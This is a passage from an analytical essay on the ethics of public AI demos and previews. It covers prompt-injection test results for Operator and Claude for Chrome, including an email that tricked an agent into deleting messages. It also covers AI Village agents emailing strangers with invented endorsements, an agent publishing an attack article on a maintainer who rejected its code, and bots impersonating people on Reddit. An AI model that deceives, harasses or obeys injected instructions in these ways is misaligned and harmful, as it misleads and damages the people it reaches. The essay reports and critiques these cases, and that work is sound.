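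The research still has value, and a company with money may run the site more reliably than a group of students could. But someone who votes to help science is now also helping a business, which is easy to miss in the terms of use.

### Google's AI Test Kitchen

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to every adult in the United States. Google was more cautious with AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experimental models. It opened registration the same month and gradually admitted small groups of American users.

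The first model in the app was LaMDA, a conversational language model. Google built three narrow activities for it instead of an open chat box. In one, LaMDA described an imaginary place. In another, it broke a goal down into a list of steps. In the third, it talked about dogs and tried to return to dogs if the user changed the subject. Google's testers had tried to break the system beforehand, but the company warned that it could still produce inaccurate or offensive replies. In 2023 Google added MusicLM, which generated two pieces of music from a written description, and asked users to pick the better one.

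AI Test Kitchen is the clearest demo of the four cases. Nobody paid, few people could get in, and users were unlikely to depend on a chatbot that talked about dogs. But because users were confined to three activities, Google couldn't learn from them what people would do with an open-ended system. At OpenAI, according to Transcripts Wiki, testers had kept trying to use specialised prototypes for everything else, which convinced Turley's team to release something open-ended.

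The restrictions applied only to the app, not to LaMDA itself. In March 2023, Google used a smaller version of LaMDA in Bard, a general chatbot that it called an experiment and released through a waiting list.

### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, for example by operating a web browser, so its mistakes can have effects beyond a bad answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both called their first browser agents "research previews" and charged for access.

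OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. It warned that the agent would make mistakes and was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. In OpenAI's own tests on 31 such scenarios, Operator was susceptible in 23%, down from 62% before the company added protections. In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator's abilities into a feature of ChatGPT.

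In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude model read pages, click and type in the user's browser. It first opened the trial to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, which costs at least $100 a month. Before the trial, Anthropic had run 123 test attacks across 29 scenarios, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. Anthropic published these figures with the announcement. It also blocked the agent from financial sites and made it ask before purchases and other risky actions. Anthropic argued that laboratory tests could not reproduce the variety of pages and attacks on the real web. By the end of the year, all paying subscribers could use the extension.

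Releasing an ordinary product with access to people's email would be hard to justify if an attack on it worked one time in nine. A trial with 1,000 people who know that figure is easier to justify. The number of users and the developer's openness about the risk matter more here than whether users pay, although it is odd to charge people to test something.

| Test | ChatGPT | Chatbot Arena | AI Test Kitchen | Claude for Chrome |
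|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Feedback, then also professional work | Comparing models | Feedback on early models | Finding attacks and testing defences |
| Payment | Free, with subscriptions from February 2023 | Free for visitors, with business customers from September 2025 | None | Part of a subscription |
| Users | A million in five days | Anyone | Small groups | 1,000 at first |
| Duration | No end date | No end date | Changing set of demos | A few months before wider release |
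| Reliance | High | Low for visitors, higher for AI developers | Very low | Possible, since it handles real accounts |
| Staff | A small team, later a large company | Academics, later a company | An established company | An established company |
| Main use of data | OpenAI's models | Published research and paid evaluations | Google's models | Anthropic's safeguards |

Having support staff is the least useful test of whether a preview has become a product. A large company can assign support staff to even a very tentative experiment, and a successful university project may have thousands of users before it has anyone to support them.

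### Previews for a chosen few

In 2022 developers used the label "preview" to warn people that a system might not be good enough to rely on, but in 2026 Anthropic also used it for a model it considered too capable to give to everyone. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. These partners were to use it to find and repair such flaws before attackers had anything similar.

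Other developers have also restricted their strongest models, whether or not they call them previews. Google said on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI requires academic laboratories to get approval through a trusted-access programme before using GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model.

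The older, looser meaning is also still in use. In May 2026 OpenAI opened a preview of its coding agent, Codex, on phones to users on every plan, including the free one. In November it offered its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models "in preview" to subscribers for professional work. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the word "preview" alone how capable a system is or how many people can use it.

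A restricted preview is a form of gated access that resembles the early stages of the staged release Liang and colleagues proposed for research access in 2022. But the organisations that receive such a model mostly want to use it, so it can already be a product for them while the public has no access.

### Is the public doing the testing?

Critics of previews say the label lets companies run their tests on the public. Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, made a similar complaint when the Canadian findings came out. In a statement from her office, she called it disappointing that technology companies had moved so quickly without first making sure they complied with privacy law, which had covered Canadian businesses for nearly two decades when ChatGPT appeared.

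OpenAI's defence is what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from its use and applying the lessons to the next, more capable one. In the launch announcement, it credited earlier releases with helping to reduce ChatGPT's harmful and untruthful answers. Some later episodes support this defence. In May 2023 OpenAI gave subscribers a test version of ChatGPT that could browse the web. In July it learned that the tool would sometimes reproduce the full text of a page on request, which could expose material that publishers charge for. OpenAI switched browsing off, brought it back in September and ended the test in October. Testing with a limited group had let the company find and fix the fault before it opened the feature more widely.

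The public also finds faults in finished products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model so flattering that many users called it unusable. Their complaints exposed a problem that OpenAI had not caught in its own tests. But hundreds of millions of people already used the service, so exposure to the fault was not gradual.

The original ChatGPT release, which made the phrase "research preview" famous, wasn't gradual. It had no waiting list, which Rachitsky, who interviewed Turley in 2025, counts among the launch's "accidental decisions". The case for gradual exposure is therefore a poor defence of that release, though it is a good one for AI Test Kitchen or the first trial of Claude for Chrome.

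If the purpose of a preview is to learn, it also matters who sees the results. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers collect information on use, incidents and complaints after release but generally don't share it, even in summary. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a preview revealed anything that a smaller trial would have missed. Companies have some legitimate reasons for withholding this information, including protecting users' privacy and trade secrets, but a summary of the faults found and fixed would pose little risk to either.

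In September 2026 OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model that had fallen short in safety tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, said that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Iterative deployment starts from the same premise, but Barez concluded that developers need safeguards to detect and stop bad behaviour, and that companies shouldn't be the only ones who decide when to release. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's, saying that nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes were known to fail sometimes.

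Baronchelli's comparison concerns a fault the developer already knows about, whereas the best argument for public exposure is that it can reveal faults nobody has found yet. OpenAI knew in November 2022 that ChatGPT made things up and did not need a million users to confirm it, but it could not have known everything they would use the system for. A waiting list would have let OpenAI learn about those uses while exposing fewer people to the known fault.

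## Can a demo harm people who never chose to use it?

A waiting list limits how many people use an unfinished system, but it doesn't protect people who are affected by the system without using it. Unlike users, these bystanders can't read the warning, decide how far to trust the answers or close the page, and they often don't know that the demo exists.

Demos can harm bystanders in four main ways. Visitors may post the output elsewhere, as they did with Delphi's answers. The model may make false claims about real people. BlenderBot 3, for example, called a former member of the European Parliament a terrorist (Fortune, 2023), and the politician, unlike the chatbot's users, had not accepted terms that warned of untrue statements. Other people may copy the model and run it without the original safeguards, which the Alpaca team admitted it could not prevent. Finally, a system that can post comments,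 send emails or submit code can act directly on other people's sites.

Demos that act directly, such as by posting online, probably deserve the most attention. Output on a demo's own page usually harms outsiders only if a visitor shares it, and that visitor may notice that it is false or cruel. When a system posts its own output, there is no such check unless the operator adds one.

### GPT-4chan

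Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, further trained an openly available language model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racism, sexism and conspiracy theories. In June 2022 he revealed in a video that he had let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the board. According to Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board. None of them announced that it was a bot.

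4chan's users noticed that something was wrong and started threads to work out what it was. Some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Blank posts eventually exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model imitated these posts by leaving out the text, but it couldn't attach a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

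GPT-4chan was also an ordinary public demo. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in the online magazine The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher opened a website where anyone could talk to the model and put its weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People on 4chan, unlike visitors to the website, didn't know they were talking to a model.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but its feature for restricting access to a model wasn't ready. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" on the discussion page for *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, but he kept the model online at first. His reasons, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, were that Kilcher had warned clearly about the model's flaws and that the site had disabled the tool for trying it in a browser. Hugging Face then restricted access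 and soon afterwards removed it altogether. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Another developer later took up the idea in *GPT4chan Series Release*, with two newer models trained on other 4chan boards.

Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated an open letter condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by early July. Liang and Reich accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. They objected to Kilcher's decision to covertly post tens of thousands of hateful comments, which in their view did "not meet any test of reasonableness". The letter was hardly a rejection of public demos in general, since its signatories included Joelle Pineau, who defended BlenderBot 3 a month later, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute behind Delphi at the time.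 Liang's own team launched Alpaca the following year.

Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google, also opposed the unrestricted deployment. But a mass condemnation of one independent researcher struck him as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and vile language, that he hadn't released the code for the bots, and that the model could be useful for research. He repeatedly asked critics for a concrete instance of harm that someone couldn't have caused with an older model or a list of swear words. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, had called the project an experiment on people without their consent, on a forum with many underage users and members of the groups the posts attacked.

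Kilcher asked for an example of someone who had been harmed, and nobody gave one. But the people best placed to report any harm were anonymous and, for most of the experiment, didn't know it was happening. It would also be very hard to trace the effect of one more hateful post on a board full of them. The lack of a known victim is therefore weak evidence either way. Kurenkov's conclusion in The Gradient seems about right, that the project was harmful and unethical to some extent, though not grossly so, and that entertainment or a fun experiment was not a good enough reason for even a little harm.

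### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit by University of Zurich researchers is a boundary case because they never showed anyone a demo. It is still a useful comparison because they did something similar to Kilcher's prank, but for a serious purpose and with an ethics committee's approval.

The Zurich team ran their study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Earlier studies of AI persuasion had mostly used paid participants who knew someone was observing them, and the team wanted to see what happened in a real debate.

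*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of the study, describes a largely automated procedure. Software selected new posts that didn't require knowledge of recent events and assigned each at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
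- In the community condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the team commented on 1,061 posts. It excluded those that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for analysis. The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community ones 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by people. No user had said they suspected that an AI was writing the replies.

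Some of this advantage may have come from lying. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the moderators' finding that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison quotes a comment that invented the immigration histories of half a dozen relatives. A person who argues honestly can't invent a life story to suit the argument. Guessing at people's personal details gained the researchers almost nothing, since personalised and generic replies differed by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

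The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they thought the work could help communities like Reddit protect themselves from malicious uses of AI. iAfrica reported that the researchers' instructions to their models falsely said that Reddit's users had given informed consent.

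The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. They objected to the deception and impersonation. According to The Decoder, they also alleged that the team had added personalisation without a further ethics review. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal.

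Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum as a whole. People who come to have their assumptions challenged need to trust that they are talking to other people, and she asked whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. A reviewer who considers only whether each reply might upset its reader could easily miss this kind of harm.

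Within days, Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. A university spokesperson told the news site 404 Media that the ethics committee had warned the team that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The committee also promised stricter reviews that would include consulting online communities before an experiment begins.

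### Agents that contact strangers

In AI Village, an ongoing public experiment, the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents computers, email accounts, a group chat and a common goal. Anyone can follow the agents' progress online. Unlike these viewers, the people whom the agents contact have not chosen to engage with an experiment.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in 2025 in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents were promoting a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and a puzzle game they had built. Most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International, for example, had twice declined the benefits tool, but in later emails to other organisations the agents claimed that Heifer had validated it or was deploying it globally. The agents had also invented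 most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

On 22 December 2025 the team gave ten agents a new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, includes a model-written narrative that may contain errors. The narrative describes the agents sending hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, carefully verifying that each had been sent, and receiving very few replies.

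One recipient was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from the project's logs. An agent found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code and about six minutes later had emailed him six paragraphs of gratitude. The email gave the model and AI Village as its source, with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system whose conversations were public by default. Pike responded on social media with obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember being so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop", and Dan Abramov, a software developer, wrote back to the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

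Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. He conceded that the team probably should have given that instruction after the earlier emails. But he thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, and argued that the team can't learn how well agents handle real tasks without letting them interact with the real world.

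#### The attack on a software maintainer

An agent did more serious damage in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. According to 404 Media, the agent accused him in the article of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI wrote it. Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires human involvement in new code, and that he had prepared this task for beginners to learn from.

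The agent later posted an apology. Its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before the agent published it. The agent's settings included a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

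It is uncertain how much the agent did on its own. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. His evidence included 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts written faster than a person could have managed. These are one person's careful estimates, and the anonymous operator's story is hard to check. The operator was responsible in any case. If their account is true, they gave a system the means to publish articles about real people and set it up so that nobody would read the articles first.

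Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. These usually came from people who had read its article but not his explanation. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, and its account became inactive only after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

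#### Other unexpected emails

Most agents that contact strangers do nothing so dramatic. *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a system built at Stanford that emailed academics on its own, including the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin, whom it asked about a recent paper. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails from AI systems. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an agent explaining that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and must never claim to be human. Schneier seemed more amused than offended, and remarked that plenty of humans write to him in the same way.

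Agents can also reach outsiders during tests meant to be private. Willison (2026) records several such incidents at AI companies and a government institute.

### What did the operators owe the people they contacted?

Kilcher and the Zurich researchers should at least have told people they were talking to a machine. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, which counts in the researchers' favour, but the forum's rules excluded AI-generated comments. Telling them afterwards was better than never telling them, but it came too late for anyone who would have refused to take part or who had changed their mind because of a life story the software made up.

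The AI Village emails make it fairly clear that disclosure alone would not have been enough. The email Pike received was openly from an AI, and he was still furious. A label lets recipients stop reading, but only after the email has arrived. Willison argued that a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and he objected more to the lack of human review than to the mistakes in the emails. He also noticed that some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the agent had signed itself "Claude Opus 4.5". MJ Rathbun was also recognisably an AI agent, but Shambaugh still didn't know whom to ask to stop it. A useful disclosure would name the person or organisation responsible and give a way to contact them.

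Binksmith has a point that one unwanted email is a small burden, and people send unsolicited emails to strangers all the time. But a human sender has to spend time on each email, which limits how many they write. Agents don't have this limit, so a small burden per recipient can still add up to a lot of wasted time.

The AI Village team could also have learned much of what it wanted to know without sending the emails. Its most interesting finding was that the agents' claims became increasingly exaggerated, and the team could have seen this in unsent drafts. Volunteers could have supplied the replies, and people who wanted help could have asked for it through a website like the prototype the agents built after the complaints. Volunteers might well behave differently from strangers, so this would be less realistic, but the team could have tried it first.

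The Zurich researchers could have asked the forum's moderators for permission without spoiling the experiment, though asking each person for consent probably would have spoiled it. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. They might have refused this study, but the researchers could then have looked for another forum or worked without live users. OpenAI had already done the latter, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

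The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun should have read anything it wrote about a named person before it was published. Reading the 1,100-word article about Shambaugh would have taken about five minutes. A label or an apology was not enough, because the article could damage his reputation among people who never saw the reply.

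## Does a research purpose change what users are owed?

People who visit a demo have chosen to use it, unlike strangers who receive an agent's emails. Developers still have obligations to demo users, and a research purpose could strengthen or weaken those obligations. Medical ethicists worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots existed, because doctors also try new treatments on patients who come to them for help.

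### Research and practice

The distinction between practice and research comes from *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of ethical principles that the US Department of Health and Human Services still publishes. A national commission created by Congress wrote it to guide research on people. The commission defined practice as interventions meant solely to benefit an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and reach conclusions, and so to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A doctor who prescribes a drug to make a patient better is practising medicine, but one who gives it to half of a group of patients to find out whether it works is doing research, even if the patients benefit.

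The commission warned that a procedure isn't research merely because it is "experimental", meaning new or untested. A surgeon who tries an unusual technique on one patient has departed from normal practice without necessarily starting a study. But the commission wanted doctors to put radically new procedures through formal research early, to find out whether they were safe and effective.

On this view, whether a demo is research depends on what someone does with the software, not on whether it is called a "research prototype." BlenderBot 3's demo involved research on its visitors, because Meta collected their conversations to learn how to build better chatbots. A page that shows off a model and keeps no log is more like the surgeon's unusual technique, but it isn't practice either, because the team didn't build it solely for the visitor's benefit. Its visitors have neither the protections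 of a study nor a professional working for them.

The commission also thought that telling volunteers what a reasonable patient would want to know was not enough, because volunteers take risks that their own care doesn't require and may want to know considerably more about those risks. It suggested a standard of "the reasonable volunteer", who can decide whether to take part knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for their care and perhaps not fully understood. Developers usually label a system as research to lower people's expectations of it, but by the commission's reasoning, people should also expect a fuller explanation from the developers.

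The comparison with medicine is limited because most visitors to a demo risk a silly answer, not an injury. The commission itself thought the extent of protection should depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. A few clear sentences are probably enough for a demo that generates music.

### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks to society. Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. By this definition, a product can be as experimental as a demo. ChatGPT, for example, was still experimental when OpenAI began charging for it in February 2023.

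Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, developers can still change it easily, but nobody knows how it will affect society. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on the technology too much to change it. Van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting it. The usual response is to try to predict the effects better, but he thinks predictions will always miss something. He argues that every introduction of a new technology is in practice an experiment, and that people who acknowledge this can run it responsibly.

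Calling a careless launch an "experiment" can make it sound more rigorous than it is. The *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments and new technologies says that one contributor, Hansson, distinguishes scientific experiments from mere observation. A team that puts up a page and waits to see what happens is only observing, and barely doing so if it keeps no records. Van de Poel would agree that such a team is experimenting badly, because the trial-and-error learning he has in mind requires someone to notice the errors.

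Earlier writers had proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such experiments are acceptable. Van de Poel thinks it suits technology poorly. Developers often can't identify everyone a technology will affect, requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, and the information needed for a decision may not exist yet. The first two objections are weak for a demo's visitors, because developers can ask each one for consent on the demo page. But they apply fully to bystanders, such as the politician whom BlenderBot 3 called a terrorist.

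Van de Poel therefore drew on three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) and derived sixteen conditions for experimental technology. He means the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and allows that stronger moral reasons can override them.

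#### How a public demo fares

Van de Poel asks developers to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks before they involve the public. One such way is an audit like the Delphi team's, which used 8,000 plain statements about human rights. It requires no visitors, so a team can run one before launch.

Containment means limiting harm as far as reasonably possible. A hosted demo contains harm fairly well while its output stays on the page. Delphi's links for sharing answers brought in visitors but made harm harder to contain. Publishing a model's weights largely gives up containment, because the developer can no longer control who runs the model.

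Most public demos don't meet the condition of gradual scaling. Van de Poel takes this condition from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social reforms to start in a limited part of society so that mistakes would stay small and people could learn from them. Google's AI Test Kitchen came close to meeting it. Delphi was open to everyone from the first day, though its team could have invited some AI researchers first or limited the number of questions per day.

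Van de Poel wants developers to monitor the data and the risks while also dealing with privacy, which makes monitoring difficult. A team that keeps no log protects its visitors' privacy but can't find out if the model gave one of them dangerous advice. A small project might reasonably compromise by reading a random sample of conversations each day, with names removed, and then deleting them.

Developers must also be able and willing to change the experiment or stop it. A team that hosts its own demo can do either within minutes. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the Delphi team added a disclaimer within days and then three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. These changes show willingness, though the team might have decided more calmly if it had agreed before launch which failures would make it close the page.

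Van de Poel replaces individual consent with four conditions. People should be informed, able to influence the experiment and able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimised body should approve it. Informing visitors is easy, and they can withdraw by closing the page, although this doesn't recover what they have already typed. Feedback buttons give them a little influence. Democratic approval makes sense for a nuclear power station but seems excessive for a student's web page, and van de Poel expects people to adapt his conditions to particular technologies.

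Several of the remaining conditions concern justice, and developers could easily overlook them. Van de Poel wants extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. Developers of an open demo can't reliably distinguish a person in despair from a prankster. BlenderBot 3's prepared answers about self-harm were a sensible precaution because they protected vulnerable visitors without identifying them. A university group that gives away a demo has no budget for compensation, which is a reason to be more careful about harm that would be hard to reverse.

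### Do people judge experiments too harshly?

A defender of demos might reply that critics dislike the idea of an experiment more than anything the researchers did. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that people react this way. It reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, including staff at a large American health system. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5.

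In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist that might prevent infections. One group of participants read that the director would have the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, and a second group read that it would go on a poster in every treatment room. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other. On average, participants rated the badge 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

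Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect in six of seven other areas. When asked about the design of self-driving cars, about 12% of people objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to an experiment comparing them. Education made almost no difference, and the health workers reacted much as the public did.

None of the descriptions mentioned asking anyone for consent. Oddly, in the four studies where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had been asked or told, compared with under 1% of those who read about a single policy. Another common complaint, from 24% of those who read about an experiment, was that the experimenter was treating people as "guinea pigs" or otherwise experimenting on them improperly. Only one of the 791 people who read about a single policy made this complaint, although an untested policy carries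 the same uncertainty.

#### The dispute over the result

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the ratings of the least-liked policies. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, which is practically the same.

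The original team then had each participant rate all three options. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) report that in four of five scenarios, the 1,955 participants rated the experiment below even their own least-liked policy. The exception was the scenario about self-driving cars, the only one that involved AI. Across the scenarios, 44% ranked the experiment worst, but 37% ranked it best.

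Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven more studies in several Western countries, with small changes to the wording and the possible answers. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that only their exact repetition of an original study found any aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that this doesn't show the effect is fragile, because the new studies' longer descriptions may have made participants less attentive.

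People may also disapprove of experiments and choose them anyway. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought that an experiment comparing them was the morally best option. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a small sample of policy experts. Some may have chosen it because the results could help them earn money later by predicting how the households would behave. Still, the difference suggests that moral disapproval in a survey is a poor guide to what people will accept.

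#### What this means for demos

The aversion is probably real in some situations, but it doesn't show that people judge demos too harshly. Meyer's result is puzzling only because people accepted either policy when it was imposed on everyone. The equivalent for a demo would be a system that people would accept as a finished product but reject as a prototype. Delphi doesn't fit that description, because a product that told a woman she should die would have caused at least as much anger.

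Dietvorst and colleagues similarly argue that people objected to an experiment by the dating site OkCupid because it lied to users about how well they matched, which would be wrong with or without an experiment. The invented life stories in the Zurich study on Reddit are open to much the same objection.

The research does support the narrower complaint that a team that openly studies its visitors may attract more criticism than one that releases the same system without studying them. Meyer and colleagues worry that such reactions will lead organisations to skip experiments or run them in secret. Demo teams have a similar incentive to leave out the consent page. It would be better to criticise them for bad answers or weak safeguards than for admitting that they collect data.

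### Reasons for treating demos differently

The best argument for a separate moral category is that a demo's users may also be research subjects. If researchers record users' behavior to learn from it, they owe those users an explanation and a real chance to refuse. But this adds to researchers' duties, so it can't excuse a lower standard of care. The added duties also depend on whether users are being studied, which doesn't separate demos from products very well, because companies study their users too and some demos record nothing.

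Demos also differ from most products because their makers know they are unfinished and normally admit it. This admission helps visitors decide how much to trust an answer, but it doesn't excuse a fault the team could have fixed or blocked before launch. A team that knows of a serious fault has a stronger reason to restrict access than one that doesn't. The Alpaca team, for example, deserves credit for reporting that its model would write fluent misinformation on request, but anyone could still use the demo to produce it.

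Another argument is that the demo benefits science. The Belmont Report allows researchers to weigh knowledge that helps society against risks to participants, so a scientific benefit can justify some risk. But that benefit has to come from the public demo, not just the model. Jiang and colleagues list several later studies that built on Delphi, including one that used its moral knowledge to guide software agents in interactive stories and another that used it to help detect unsafe dialogue. Those researchers needed access to the model, but they didn't need millions of people to ask it questions. The public's questions did expose failures and help train a better version, but that benefit is only part of Delphi's scientific value.

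Under the commission's principle of justice, researchers should also consider who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and should not choose subjects because they are easily available. Researchers who put a demo on a public web page are recruiting whoever is easily available. This matters little when the visitors are office workers passing the time, but more when they belong to the groups the model treats worst, since they are the most likely to get a harmful answer.

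Finally, a team can withdraw a demo at once. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels, defines an experiment partly as something that people can cancel, adjust or leave. Ease of withdrawal is the most practical difference between a demo and an established product, as Galactica and GPT-4o showed. But it depends on how much people rely on the system, so a popular demo can become hard to withdraw even if its purpose hasn't changed.

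Withdrawing a demo also can't undo the answers people have already read. If Delphi's first three million questions arrived evenly over three weeks, each extra day online meant about 140,000 more answers. Even a team that can take its demo down in a minute therefore needs to notice quickly when it should.

### Does the label change the harm?

Opponents of a separate category for research demos argue that a bad answer does the same damage whatever the developer calls the system. This is clearly right about bystanders, who never see the label, and mostly right about visitors in despair, who may be hurt by a cruel answer even if they don't think the machine has any authority. It is less certain for ordinary advice, which usually does damage only when someone follows it, because a label could make people less likely to follow it. Developers can't simply assume that a label has this effect.

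Opponents might add that research demos are more dangerous than products because small teams monitor them less. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and the known cases are mixed. Galactica's eight-person team admitted to overlooking the obvious, and the Alpaca team found its filters inadequate only after launch. But Tay came from one of the largest software companies in the world, and the Delphi team updated its demo three times in three weeks. A small team can watch a hundred visitors quite closely. The danger is having more visitors than the team can watch, which can happen to a large company too. This is a good reason to limit a demo's audience, whoever runs it.

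### Counting bad answers

A popular demo can produce a large number of bad answers even if most of its answers are good. The expected number is the number of queries multiplied by the error rate. For Delphi's four million queries, GeekWire's figure for public questions implies a disagreement rate of roughly 20%:

4,000,000 × 0.20 = 800,000 disputed answers

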